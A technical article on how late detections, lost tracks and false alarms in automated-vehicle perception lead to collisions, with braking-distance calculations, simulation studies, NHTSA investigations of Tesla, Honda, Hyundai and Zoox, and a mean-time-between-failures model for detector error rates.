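A car can hit an obstacle that its system detected correctly if the detection came too late. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a car needs 62 m to stop, assuming the same half-second delay and 8 m/s² of braking as before. If the system confirms a stationary car 50 m ahead, the confirmation comes only 0.43 seconds too late to avoid a collision, but the impact speed is about 50 km/h.

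### Impact speed after a late detection

Every metre of braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed. If the system confirms an obstacle at distance Z, the impact speed is

v_impact = √(v² − 2a·(Z − v·t))

With Z = 50 m, the car covers 13.9 m during the delay and has 36.1 m left for braking. Braking reduces the square of its speed from 772 to 772 − 2 × 8 × 36.1 = 194 m²/s², so it reaches the obstacle at 13.9 m/s, or 50 km/h. The table gives the impact speed for other distances, assuming braking of 5 m/s² on the wet road.

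| Distance at confirmation | Impact speed, dry road | Impact speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 91 m | 0 | 0 |
| 75 m | 0 | 46 km/h |
| 62 m | 0 | 61 km/h |
| 60 m | 21 km/h | 63 km/h |
| 55 m | 38 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 50 m | 50 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 40 m | 68 km/h | 81 km/h |
| 30 m | 82 km/h | 89 km/h |

The first few metres of delay raise the impact speed the most, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of the stopping distance. If the system confirms an obstacle 2 m too late, the car hits it at 21 km/h. An extra quarter of a second of tracking, in which the car travels 7 m, raises the impact speed from zero to 38 km/h.

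How badly people are hurt depends on what the car hits. When a car runs into a stationary car of the same weight at 50 km/h, both end up moving at roughly 25 km/h, so the occupants of each undergo a speed change of about 25 km/h. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) uses 15 m/s (54 km/h) as the speed above which severe injuries become likely in a crash between two cars. By the formula, a car that starts at 100 km/h exceeds that speed at impact if it confirms the obstacle less than 48 m away on a dry road, or less than 69 m away on a wet one. Hitting a light wooden box at the same speed would mostly damage the car.

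Pedestrians are at risk at much lower speeds. The AAA Foundation estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10% at an impact speed of 23 mph (37 km/h), 25% at 32 mph (51 km/h) and 50% at 42 mph (68 km/h). A car travelling at 50 km/h in a town needs 19 m to stop, so if it confirms a pedestrian only 10 m ahead, about 0.65 seconds too late, it hits the person at 43 km/h.

### Lost tracks and wrong measurements

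Late detection is one of several errors that leave a car too little room to stop. The figures below are for a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 100 km/h on a dry road and brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as its software calculates that it must.

| Error | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| System never detects the vehicle | 100 km/h |
| System confirms the vehicle at 50 m | 50 km/h |
| Track disappears for 0.4 s just as braking begins | 48 km/h |
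| Distance 20% too large throughout | 47 km/h |
| Closing speed 10 m/s too low throughout | 83 km/h |

If the system never detects the vehicle, only the driver can prevent a full-speed crash.

A lost track can do nearly as much harm as a late one when the car releases its brakes, as Tesla's manual describes for its AEB. Suppose a car would have stopped exactly at the obstacle, but its brakes release for τ seconds while it is travelling at speed u. The car covers u·τ metres without slowing, so it runs out of road with that much braking still to do:

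v_impact = √(2a·u·τ)

With u = 27.8 m/s and τ = 0.4 s, the impact speed is 13.3 m/s, or 48 km/h. If the same gap begins later in the stop, when the car has slowed to 50 km/h, the impact speed falls to 34 km/h. A gap is therefore most damaging at the start of hard braking, and real brakes make it worse because they need time to rebuild pressure. A gap that ends before the car has to brake does no harm, provided the tracker picks up the object again at once. A car that starts braking 10 m early can lose the obstacle for 0.36 seconds at 100 km/h and still stop in time.

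Distance errors matter most when they are in the same direction in every frame, as they are after a stereo pair has drifted out of alignment. If the system overestimates every distance by 20%, a vehicle that should start braking 62 m from an obstacle starts braking at 52 m.

A wrong speed estimate can be worse. If the tracker estimates that the stationary vehicle is moving away at 10 m/s (36 km/h), it calculates a closing speed of 17.8 m/s instead of 27.8, and the required deceleration doesn't reach 8 m/s² until the gap is down to 29 m. Two stereo measurements a quarter of a second apart can easily produce an error of that size. The tracker has more than a second to correct it, though, because the car takes that long to get from 62 m to 29 m. An impact at the full 83 km/h would require the error to persist, for example because the tracker keeps starting a new track.

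### Simulated dropouts

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested how errors like these affect a car's braking. Their simulated car had lidar, a learned detector, a simple tracker and two controllers. One kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and the other applied emergency braking when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. To study attacks in which someone places objects by the road to confuse the lidar, they changed the detector's output directly rather than simulating the attacks. They made real objects vanish, added false ones or shifted distances. For comparison, they ran six traffic scenarios 120 times each without errors.

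On the highway, the car never hit the vehicle it was following when the detector worked normally. When that vehicle vanished from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began to brake 0.6 seconds later, on average, than in the runs without errors. The lowest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds.

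Losing 0.6 seconds matters so much for this design because it halves the closing speed the car can remove before impact. A car that closes on an obstacle at speed v, with a time to collision of T, and brakes at a can stop in time only if v is no more than 2aT. The simulated car braked at up to 6 m/s² in normal runs, so it could remove at most 52 km/h with 1.2 seconds left and 26 km/h with 0.6 seconds left. An emergency brake needs to act before the last possible moment to have any time in reserve for a dropout.

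In stop-and-go traffic, dropouts caused fewer collisions, but the car came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors. When the software overestimated distances by 20% on the highway, the car braked half a second late and the time to collision fell below one second in 18.7% of runs. Flickering detections, which appeared and disappeared in alternate frames, made the car brake and release repeatedly in 52.4% of runs.

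The researchers also tried slowing the car as a precaution when detections became unstable, without changing the detector. Highway collisions after dropouts fell from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, but the average journey became 6.8% longer.

Much of this applies to cameras as well, because the controllers received only a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a camera system passes on the same kind of list. A camera-based car might do worse, because lidar measures distance far more precisely and a camera tracker needs more frames to recover the speed of an object that has reappeared. The 27.3% figure is the share of runs that ended in a collision after the researchers had removed the vehicle ahead from the controllers' input, so it does not measure how often such gaps occur on the road. A tracker that keeps predicting an object's position while it is undetected would avoid many of these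 crashes.

The exact numbers should also be read with some caution. Ganiuly and colleagues report that the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds in the runs without errors, yet the emergency brake, which should act only below 1.2 seconds, triggered in 6.1% of them. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, and it agrees with the car-following simulations of 2020, in which long gaps in detection also did the most harm.

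### Where a miss is most dangerous

Popov and colleagues, some of them from the Intel team behind the MTBF model, studied which kinds of driving make a missed detection most harmful. In their stochastic model, a simulated car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is on open road or at an intersection, fast or slow, and braking or not. The rates of switching between states come from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads at up to 80 km/h. Each time the car enters a braking state, there is a hazard ahead, which the perception system may fail to detect for a while.

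When driving decisions were perfect and the perception system missed one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours (about a year of nonstop driving) was 0.1%. When the system missed one hazard in 10,000, the probability was about 0.01%. Popov and colleagues call both miss rates very optimistic.

At the same miss rate, harm was greatest in fast driving on the open road, followed by fast driving in intersections, slow driving in intersections and slow driving on the open road. Fast driving comes first because, in the model, serious accidents can happen only above 15 m/s. Exposure probably explains the rest of the order. The recorded drivers went from steady fast driving to braking 2,870 times on the open road and only twice inside an intersection. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers should first improve detection in fast driving on open roads.

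Another result seems to contradict the table of impact speeds, because the length of the delay before the system noticed an overlooked hazard had almost no effect on safety. In the model, these delays average 0.8 seconds in fast driving on open road, enough to turn a safe stop at 100 km/h into a crash at well over 60 km/h. However, the accident rate after a late detection is an input to the model, and it is the same whether the detection is slightly late or very late. The model also counts any deceleration above 2 m/s² as the response to a hazard, and most such braking leaves plenty of room. A delay therefore matters little on average but a great deal in the rare cases where the car is already near its stopping distance, and the model doesn't separate these cases from the rest.

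### Track tests and crash records

Track tests show how production cars respond to a real object at a known distance. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published tests of pedestrian AEB in the dark. It drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road, and varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80% of their runs. Both slowed little or not at all when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing, which help human drivers see the wearer. The Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run.

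A car can stop from 25 mph well within the reach of its headlamps, so the two cars probably failed to recognise a person who was in range. A detector may classify bright strips moving in the dark as separate lights instead of a human figure. The Forester uses a stereo pair, while the other two combine a single camera with radar. Stereo can measure the distance to an upright object without recognising it, which would explain the difference. But the test included only one stereo model, so the cause could equally be Subaru's software, its training images or a lower threshold for braking.

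In the largest recent study of crash records, cars with AEB ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than similar cars without it. The 2025 study covered about 98 million vehicles and came from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with the US transport department. The reduction was 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for models from 2021 to 2023, so the newer systems left about 11% fewer of these crashes than the older ones.

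Roughly half of rear-end crashes still happen with automatic emergency braking (AEB). The records don't show how often the detector missed the vehicle ahead in these crashes. AEB also fails to prevent crashes when it brakes late by design, when the closing speed is too high or when the driver overrides it.

Results for pedestrians are weaker and depend on the light. A 2022 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino found that cars with pedestrian AEB hit pedestrians 27% less often than cars without it. The reduction was about a third both in daylight and on lit roads at night, but the study found no reduction on unlit roads at night or on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. The 2025 partnership study found a reduction of only 9%, but it counted frontal crashes with everyone outside a vehicle, including cyclists. Higher speed and darkness both leave less time between detection and impact,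 because a faster car reaches the pedestrian sooner and darkness delays detection. The systems therefore help least on fast roads and unlit roads at night, where an impact is most likely to kill.

### Tesla's system in poor visibility

The US road-safety agency NHTSA has been examining how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs under driver supervision when poor visibility shortens its cameras' detection distance. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian, as Cannon reported in *NHTSA investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature following crashes*. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it either closes a case or presses for a recall.

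NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, along with six more incidents for review. The alleged defect is specific to the degradation detection system, software that Tesla added when it dropped radar and moved to cameras alone in 2021. The system is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver, but NHTSA suspects that it fails to detect this or warns too late. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

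Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver can make up for such a failure only with enough warning. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a driver needs 90 m to stop. A car travelling at that speed covers this distance in 3.2 seconds, so the warning has to come at least that long before a collision. On a wet road, the driver needs more warning.

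Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In the paper that closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA also cites Tesla's April 2025 statement that "direct photon-counting", a new way of reading the camera sensor, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update to the degradation software or which cars had it.

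On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. These figures would show how fast a car could safely drive in each condition. If fog reduced the detection distance to 40 m, for example, a car on a wet road could stop in time only from 64 km/h or less. The agency also asked about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections.

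The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA describes it as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the related emails, test records and technical reports. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains an analysis of situations in which radar detects what cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown. The document's title suggests the same, but doesn't show whether Tesla tested the claim, which radar it used, or whether the result applies to these nine crashes.

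Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate, because the 3.2 million are all the cars in which anyone has ever activated the system, and nobody has published how far they drove with it in fog or glare. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility. The count is probably too low, since Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all crashes consistently. The crashes show how the system fails, but without comparable figures for human drivers in the same conditions, they don't show whether it fails more often than people do.

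Tesla's replies are mostly not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one reply in the earlier stage was entirely confidential, and in March 2026 Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its data on eight of the incidents. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to be still open, with no published finding and no recall.

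## How false alarms cause collisions

When a car brakes for an obstacle that doesn't exist, the main danger is usually a rear-end collision. The driver behind sees no reason for the car to brake, reacts late and may hit it. Most unnecessary braking doesn't cause a collision, because the driver behind has left enough distance or the false alarm is short. False alarms can also lead to crashes indirectly, if drivers switch off a system that annoys them or engineers make it less sensitive.

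### How much room the follower loses

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed v. A false alarm makes the front car brake at a for T seconds, after which it holds its new, lower speed. The driver behind reacts after τ seconds and then brakes in exactly the same way. The follower repeats the front car's motion τ seconds late, so it travels for τ seconds longer at the old speed v, while the front car spends those τ seconds at the new speed v − a·T. The difference is the room that the follower loses:

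gap lost = v·τ − (v − a·T)·τ = a·T·τ

If a car brakes at 8 m/s² during a one-second false alarm and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between them shrinks by 12 m. If the false alarm lasts two seconds, the gap shrinks by 24 m. The table also includes a follower that brakes automatically after half a second and a distracted driver who takes 2.5 seconds.

| Duration of braking at 8 m/s² | Reaction 0.5 s | Reaction 1.5 s | Reaction 2.5 s |
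|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2 m | 6 m | 10 m |
| 1 s | 4 m | 12 m | 20 m |
| 2 s | 8 m | 24 m | 40 m |
| Full stop from 100 km/h | 14 m | 42 m | 69 m |

The duration of false alarms therefore matters as much as their frequency. A half-second false alarm endangers only drivers following within 6 m, and few follow that closely at motorway speed, so ten of them may cause no harm. A single two-second false alarm endangers any driver following closer than 24 m, which at 100 km/h is a gap of less than 0.9 seconds.

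The front car loses a speed of a·T, so the gap shrinks by that speed multiplied by the follower's reaction time. If the front car slows by 8 m/s gently over four seconds, the gap shrinks by the same 12 m as in one second of hard braking, provided the follower notices the gentle braking just as quickly.

A following vehicle that brakes less hard loses more of its gap. If it brakes at only b instead of a, the loss grows by (a·T)²/2 × (1/b − 1/a). For a loaded lorry that brakes at 5 m/s², a 12 m loss becomes 14 m and a 24 m loss becomes 34 m.

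Collisions caused by false alarms are usually milder than those caused by missed detections. The speed difference between the two cars grows only until the follower starts to brake or the front car stops braking. If both cars brake equally hard, the difference can't exceed their deceleration multiplied by the follower's reaction time or the duration of the false alarm, whichever is shorter. At a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the limit is 8 m/s (29 km/h) for a one-second false alarm and 12 m/s (43 km/h) for one lasting 1.5 seconds or more. A car travelling at 100 km/h that never detects a stationary vehicle can hit it at that speed.

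### The 20-metre result

Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye calculated that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h can cause a severe collision only if the following vehicle is less than 20 m behind, a gap of 0.55 seconds at that speed. Because so few situations meet this condition, they concluded that false alarms play an "inferior role" on motorways and left them out of their estimate of the collision rate.

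The result assumes that both cars travel at 130 km/h in the same lane, that the false alarm makes the front car brake at 8 m/s², and that a collision is severe when the speed difference exceeds 30 km/h. The paper gives a reaction time of 0.5 seconds for a related calculation but none for this one. The figures are also not quite consistent. One second of braking at 8 m/s² slows the front car by only 29 km/h, so a severe collision would also require something else, such as a follower that is still accelerating. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the simple model above gives a limit of almost exactly 20 m, but for a false alarm of two seconds rather than one. The 20 m limit is best read as a rough indication that only very close followers are at risk of a severe crash.

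The 30 km/h limit also suits car occupants much better than motorcyclists, who have no bodywork around them. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for secondary collisions, which can be worse than the first. For example, a light impact can push a car into the next lane, where faster traffic may hit it.

### The Tesla braking investigation

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed suddenly on clear roads. The investigation had grown to cover 695,000 cars by 29 June 2026, when NHTSA closed it without requiring any action from Tesla. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), NHTSA's closing document, explains why.

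The braking happened while adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's steering systems was on, and the agency treated it as separate from AEB. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) at motorway speed within one to three seconds. Many described sunny weather with shadows on the road. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lanes. The agency identified no collisions and judged that the gap to the cars behind had not shrunk enough to cause one.

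The gap formula supports that judgement for ordinary traffic. When a car slows by 10 to 20 mph, the gap to a follower with a 1.5-second reaction time shrinks by 7 to 13 m. At 100 km/h, the cars collide only if the follower is within about a quarter to half a second of the car ahead.

The agency also cited the fall in reports. It counted 314 complaints when it opened the investigation, then 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed unexpected slowing. Part of the data was also consistent with Tesla's move to cameras alone in mid-2021, which is some evidence that cameras without radar produced more false alarms, at least at first.

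Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often cars brake unnecessarily. NHTSA's opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), gives 354 complaints, 40 more than the closing document reports for the same date. Within months the number reached at least 750, according to Fox Business' *Over 750 Tesla drivers report phantom braking when using driving automation systems*. NHTSA noted that complaints tended to arrive around recalls and news coverage, so publicity can raise the count without any change in the cars. Tesla's records contained 25,731 incidents, about 22 for each of the 1,182 complaints the agency eventually received.

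The later decline is just as hard to interpret. The software updates may well have caused much of it, but some owners will have sold their cars, got used to the braking or stopped using cruise control. The figures also leave out Teslas built after 2022, and nobody has compared them with the distance driven with the system on.

The absence of collisions is stronger evidence, because owners are more likely to report a crash than a false alarm that only frightened them. If none of about 25,900 incidents ended in a collision, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of incidents) puts the true rate below about 1 in 8,600. But some crashes may be missing from the reports, because a driver who hits the car ahead rarely knows why it braked, and police usually blame that driver for following too closely.

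Drivers kept most of these events short by pressing the accelerator, but an empty driverless car has no one to do this. NHTSA said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

### Cases with crashes

Honda's AEB has a much worse record. It combines radar and cameras, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. NHTSA opened an investigation of 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs with 278 complaints and six reported crashes (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). Carrier Management (2024) reports that by April 2024 the investigation covered about 3 million cars, with 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 incidents involving injury. Since there were more injury incidents than crashes, the braking itself may have hurt some occupants.

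A second Honda investigation concerns the Insight and Passport. Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. According to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or called it normal.

In July 2026 Honda offered a software update for 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs. Honda's *Product Update* (2026) attributes possible unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues". Owners had already lost an eight-year class action over the same system. According to Carscoops, Honda conceded in court that the system was imperfect but argued that this alone didn't make it legally defective. French courts may face a similar question. *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) describes a complaint by eleven drivers over cars with AEB.

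Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles from 2025 and 2026 whose front-camera software could apply the brakes too early, according to NHTSA's *Forward Collision Avoidance System May Activate Brakes Unexpectedly* (2026). WOAI's *Hyundai Recalls Over 421,000 Vehicles To Fix Issue* (2026) reports that Hyundai had received 376 reports and knew of four crashes with four injuries. All four crashes were rear-end collisions, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking*.

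| Vehicles | Number investigated or recalled | Reports | Alleged crashes | Reports per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 1,182 | 0 | none |
| Honda Accord and CR-V | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 61 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 158 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 94 |

The reports come from different sources, and investigators have not confirmed that unnecessary braking caused every crash. Even so, at the crash rate in the first Honda investigation, Tesla's 1,182 complaints would have included about 19 crashes. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Tesla complaints concerned cruise control, while the Honda and Hyundai systems are emergency brakes, which are designed to brake hard.

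Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, had four collisions while its fleet numbered only 258 vehicles. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links each to hard braking by the Zoox software. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a motorcyclist, and three caused injury.

Zoox describes two such collisions. In Las Vegas in April 2024, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car, whose software wrongly expected a collision and braked. Both cars had test drivers on board.

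Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect because such situations were rare and the consequences mild. NHTSA disagreed. It had warned earlier that the risk was "particularly acute to road users behind the Zoox vehicles", according to Carscoops. Zoox filed a recall in March 2025, months after updating the software.

Strictly speaking, the Zoox collisions did not come from false alarms. The cyclist in Las Vegas was real, but the software misjudged the danger. Hyundai's software was also too sensitive to how close objects were, which suggests that at least some of its unnecessary stops involved real objects. An unnecessary stop has the same effect on the person behind whether or not the object is real. A detector with perfect precision would not have prevented these crashes, because the mistake came later, in predicting a collision or deciding how hard to brake.

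A car that stops completely creates a different danger because it remains an obstacle for later traffic. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* describes two Model 3s that stopped in motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's filings record that driver assistance was on and the speed was zero.

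Neither case is a proven false alarm. Florida police couldn't explain why the car had stopped, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. The driver may have fallen ill or braked. If a false alarm stopped the car, the gap formula would be of little use because it describes only vehicles already following it. A driver approaching a stationary car at 100 km/h needs about 90 m to notice it and stop, and at night may not see it from that far away.

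### Drivers who stop relying on the system

Some drivers switch the system off because it brakes unnecessarily. Since AEB prevents about half of rear-end crashes, a typical driver who turns it off roughly doubles the risk of one. If 5% of drivers turned it off permanently, about 25 of every 490 crashes it would have prevented would still happen. Many cars turn AEB back on at every start, which limits the added crashes. Cruise control stays off until the driver turns it on, and complaint records don't show how many owners have stopped using it.

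A driver can also leave the system on and learn to overrule it. Pressing the accelerator, as most of the Tesla drivers did, is sensible when the road is clear. But the detector in the earlier example produced about 18 false triggers for each real box in the lane, so a driver who always accelerates through unexplained braking would be right about 18 times out of 19. In the remaining case, the braking seems unexplained only because the driver hasn't seen the obstacle, and Tesla's AEB releases the brakes when the driver accelerates hard.

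False warnings probably weaken the driver's response in the same way. At 100 km/h, a staged system's chime gives the driver 1.7 seconds, but this helps only if the driver still looks up. After many false warnings, the driver may wait for confirmation, and the car travels 14 m during half a second of waiting.

### Making the system less sensitive

Engineers also respond to false alarms, often by raising the detection threshold or making the system wait longer before braking, as Uber did with its one-second hold. In the radar-and-camera test described earlier, the stricter setting removed only two false alarms for each additional miss. If a failure to brake does five times as much harm as unnecessary braking, as in the earlier example with an attentive driver, the stricter setting does more harm than it prevents. On real roads, where empty lanes are far more common than in a test, it might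 remove hundreds of false alarms for each additional miss, and could then be the better choice.

Outsiders can rarely tell from a published fix whether it reduces false alarms without delaying the response to real obstacles. NHTSA's letter on the Hyundai recall describes the remedy only as an update to the front-camera software. If the update makes the system react later, it will also react later to real obstacles. NHTSA has raised the same doubt about Tesla's reduction in unnecessary braking, as part of its investigation of crashes in poor visibility.

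Engineers can lower the risk without making the detector less sensitive by having the car adjust its braking to the traffic behind. If nobody is behind, the car can brake hard at little risk. Otherwise, by the gap formula, it can slow by up to gap/τ before the follower hits it. With a follower 15 m behind and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 10 m/s (36 km/h). Braking at 2 m/s² for a second while the software checks a doubtful object uses only 3 m of the gap.

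### Do false alarms cost efficiency or safety?

Some studies treat false alarms as a problem of efficiency and comfort. A single short false alarm causes little delay. A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² for one second and then returns to speed at 2 m/s² ends up 20 m behind where it would have been, a delay of 0.7 seconds. Long false alarms reduce efficiency more, especially when a driverless taxi stops and has to wait for help.

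False alarms hardly reduce safety when they cause brief or gentle braking on a motorway and the follower is an alert driver in a car at a normal distance. The risk falls further as more following cars brake automatically, because a reaction time of half a second cuts the gap lost in the one-second example from 12 m to 4 m. A follower that keeps the minimum distance set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is protected even if the car ahead makes an emergency stop for no reason, as long as that car brakes no harder than the rule assumes.

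The claim fails when the braking is long or when the follower is close, distracted, slow to stop or riding a motorcycle. The Honda and Hyundai reports suggest that it also fails for some emergency braking in ordinary traffic. Oboril and colleagues limit their conclusion to motorway driving and count a false alarm as potentially dangerous when the follower is very close, so they do not make the general claim.

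The number of collisions also depends on how often false alarms occur and how many hours the cars drive. Suppose a car brakes hard for nothing once every 28 hours, and one time in 1,000 the car behind is too close to react. This causes an average of one collision every 28,000 hours. The owner of a private car who drives 400 hours a year would have such a collision about once every 70 years and would regard the braking as a nuisance. An operator with 1,000 driverless taxis, each on the road for 12 hours a day, would have one every two or three days.

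## Calculating a collision rate from detector error rates

The taxi fleet's collision rate came from multiplying how often a car brakes hard for nothing by how often the car behind is too close to stop in time. Engineers can calculate a collision rate for any kind of perception error in the same way. The result depends heavily on whether a detector's misses affect isolated frames or many frames in a row, which most detector tests don't measure.

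Oboril and colleagues give the general form in their MTBF model:

collision rate = Σ (error rate × probability of being in a situation where that error causes a crash)

The sum covers errors that make a situation look safer or more dangerous than it is. The probability is the exposure to each type of error. Dividing 1 by the collision rate gives the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision.

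The taxis' false alarms cause one collision every 28,000 hours, or 0.000036 an hour. If the detector also loses the vehicle ahead for a dangerously long time once every 10,000 hours, and 20% of these misses happen when the car is closing in on that vehicle, missed detections add 0.00002 collisions an hour. The total is then 0.000056 an hour, or one collision every 18,000 hours. False alarms cause more of these collisions, but those caused by missed detections are more severe.

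### How rare misses must be on a motorway

Oboril and colleagues applied the formula to car-following on German motorways. They counted only severe collisions and left out false alarms. They also left out distance and speed errors, which they considered negligible compared with missed detections.

For comparison, they estimated how often human drivers have a severe crash. German motorways had 19,980 crashes with severe or fatal injuries in 2019, over 252.8 billion km of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one severe crash about every 130,000 hours. Someone who drives 400 hours a year would have one every 325 years on average.

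They took the exposure from HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. A situation counted as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was slowing down or the time to collision was below 5 seconds. They calculated that time as if the following car were accelerating at 2 m/s², so two cars at the same speed also counted if the gap between them was less than 25 m.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation | Product |
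|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | | | 19.9% |

The exposure is therefore 0.199. The paper gives 0.176 in one place, the value for the middle speed range, but its results use 0.199.

For an MTBF of 10⁶ hours, about eight times the human figure, the detector may produce at most 10⁻⁶/0.199, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶, severe misses an hour. That is one in 200,000 hours of driving, or about 14 billion frames at 20 frames a second. To match human drivers, it could have at most one severe miss in about 26,000 hours.

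The comparison with human drivers is somewhat unfair to the automated car. The human figure counts crashes that badly hurt or killed someone, while the model counts every collision with a speed difference above 30 km/h. People often escape serious injury in such collisions, so human drivers must have more of them than the injury statistics show.

### A detector tested against the target

Oboril and colleagues then did the reverse, calculating an MTBF from a detector's errors. They used PointPillars, an academic detector that works from lidar data, and 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. They counted a miss as severe if the vehicle ahead was closer than the minimum distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and a collision would have been severe. The recordings lacked detailed speeds, so the researchers assumed the vehicle ahead was standing still and the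 car was driving at the speed limit.

The detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Seventeen missed frames in 5,040 seconds is a rate of 12.1 an hour (the paper gives the unit as "errors/second"). Multiplying this by the exposure of 0.199 gives 2.4 severe collisions an hour, or an MTBF of about 25 minutes. The detector's miss rate was more than two million times the rate needed for an MTBF of 10⁶ hours.

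Oboril and colleagues meant the test as an illustration, and several of its assumptions exaggerate the danger, so a real car should not be expected to crash every 25 minutes. The most important assumption is that every missed frame counts as a new event. Counting the three misses instead of the 17 frames would give an MTBF of 2.3 hours. Three events are also too few for a reliable rate. Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with an MTBF anywhere from about 50 minutes to 11 hours.

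Counting frames can also rank detectors wrongly. In an example from Oboril and colleagues, a detector misses an object in 500 of 1,000 frames. The error rate is the same whether the misses form one gap of 500 frames or 100 gaps of five frames, but a tracker can bridge only the five-frame gaps. They planned to add error duration to the model later.

The test also counts part of the exposure twice. A detector can miss a vehicle ahead only when there is one, so the 12.1 missed frames per hour already reflect how often the Lyft cars had a vehicle close ahead. Multiplying by 0.199 applies part of the exposure again, which makes the collision rate too low. Assuming that all the missed vehicles were stationary, however, makes it too high. Dividing the missed frames by the time the cars spent behind another vehicle would avoid the double counting.

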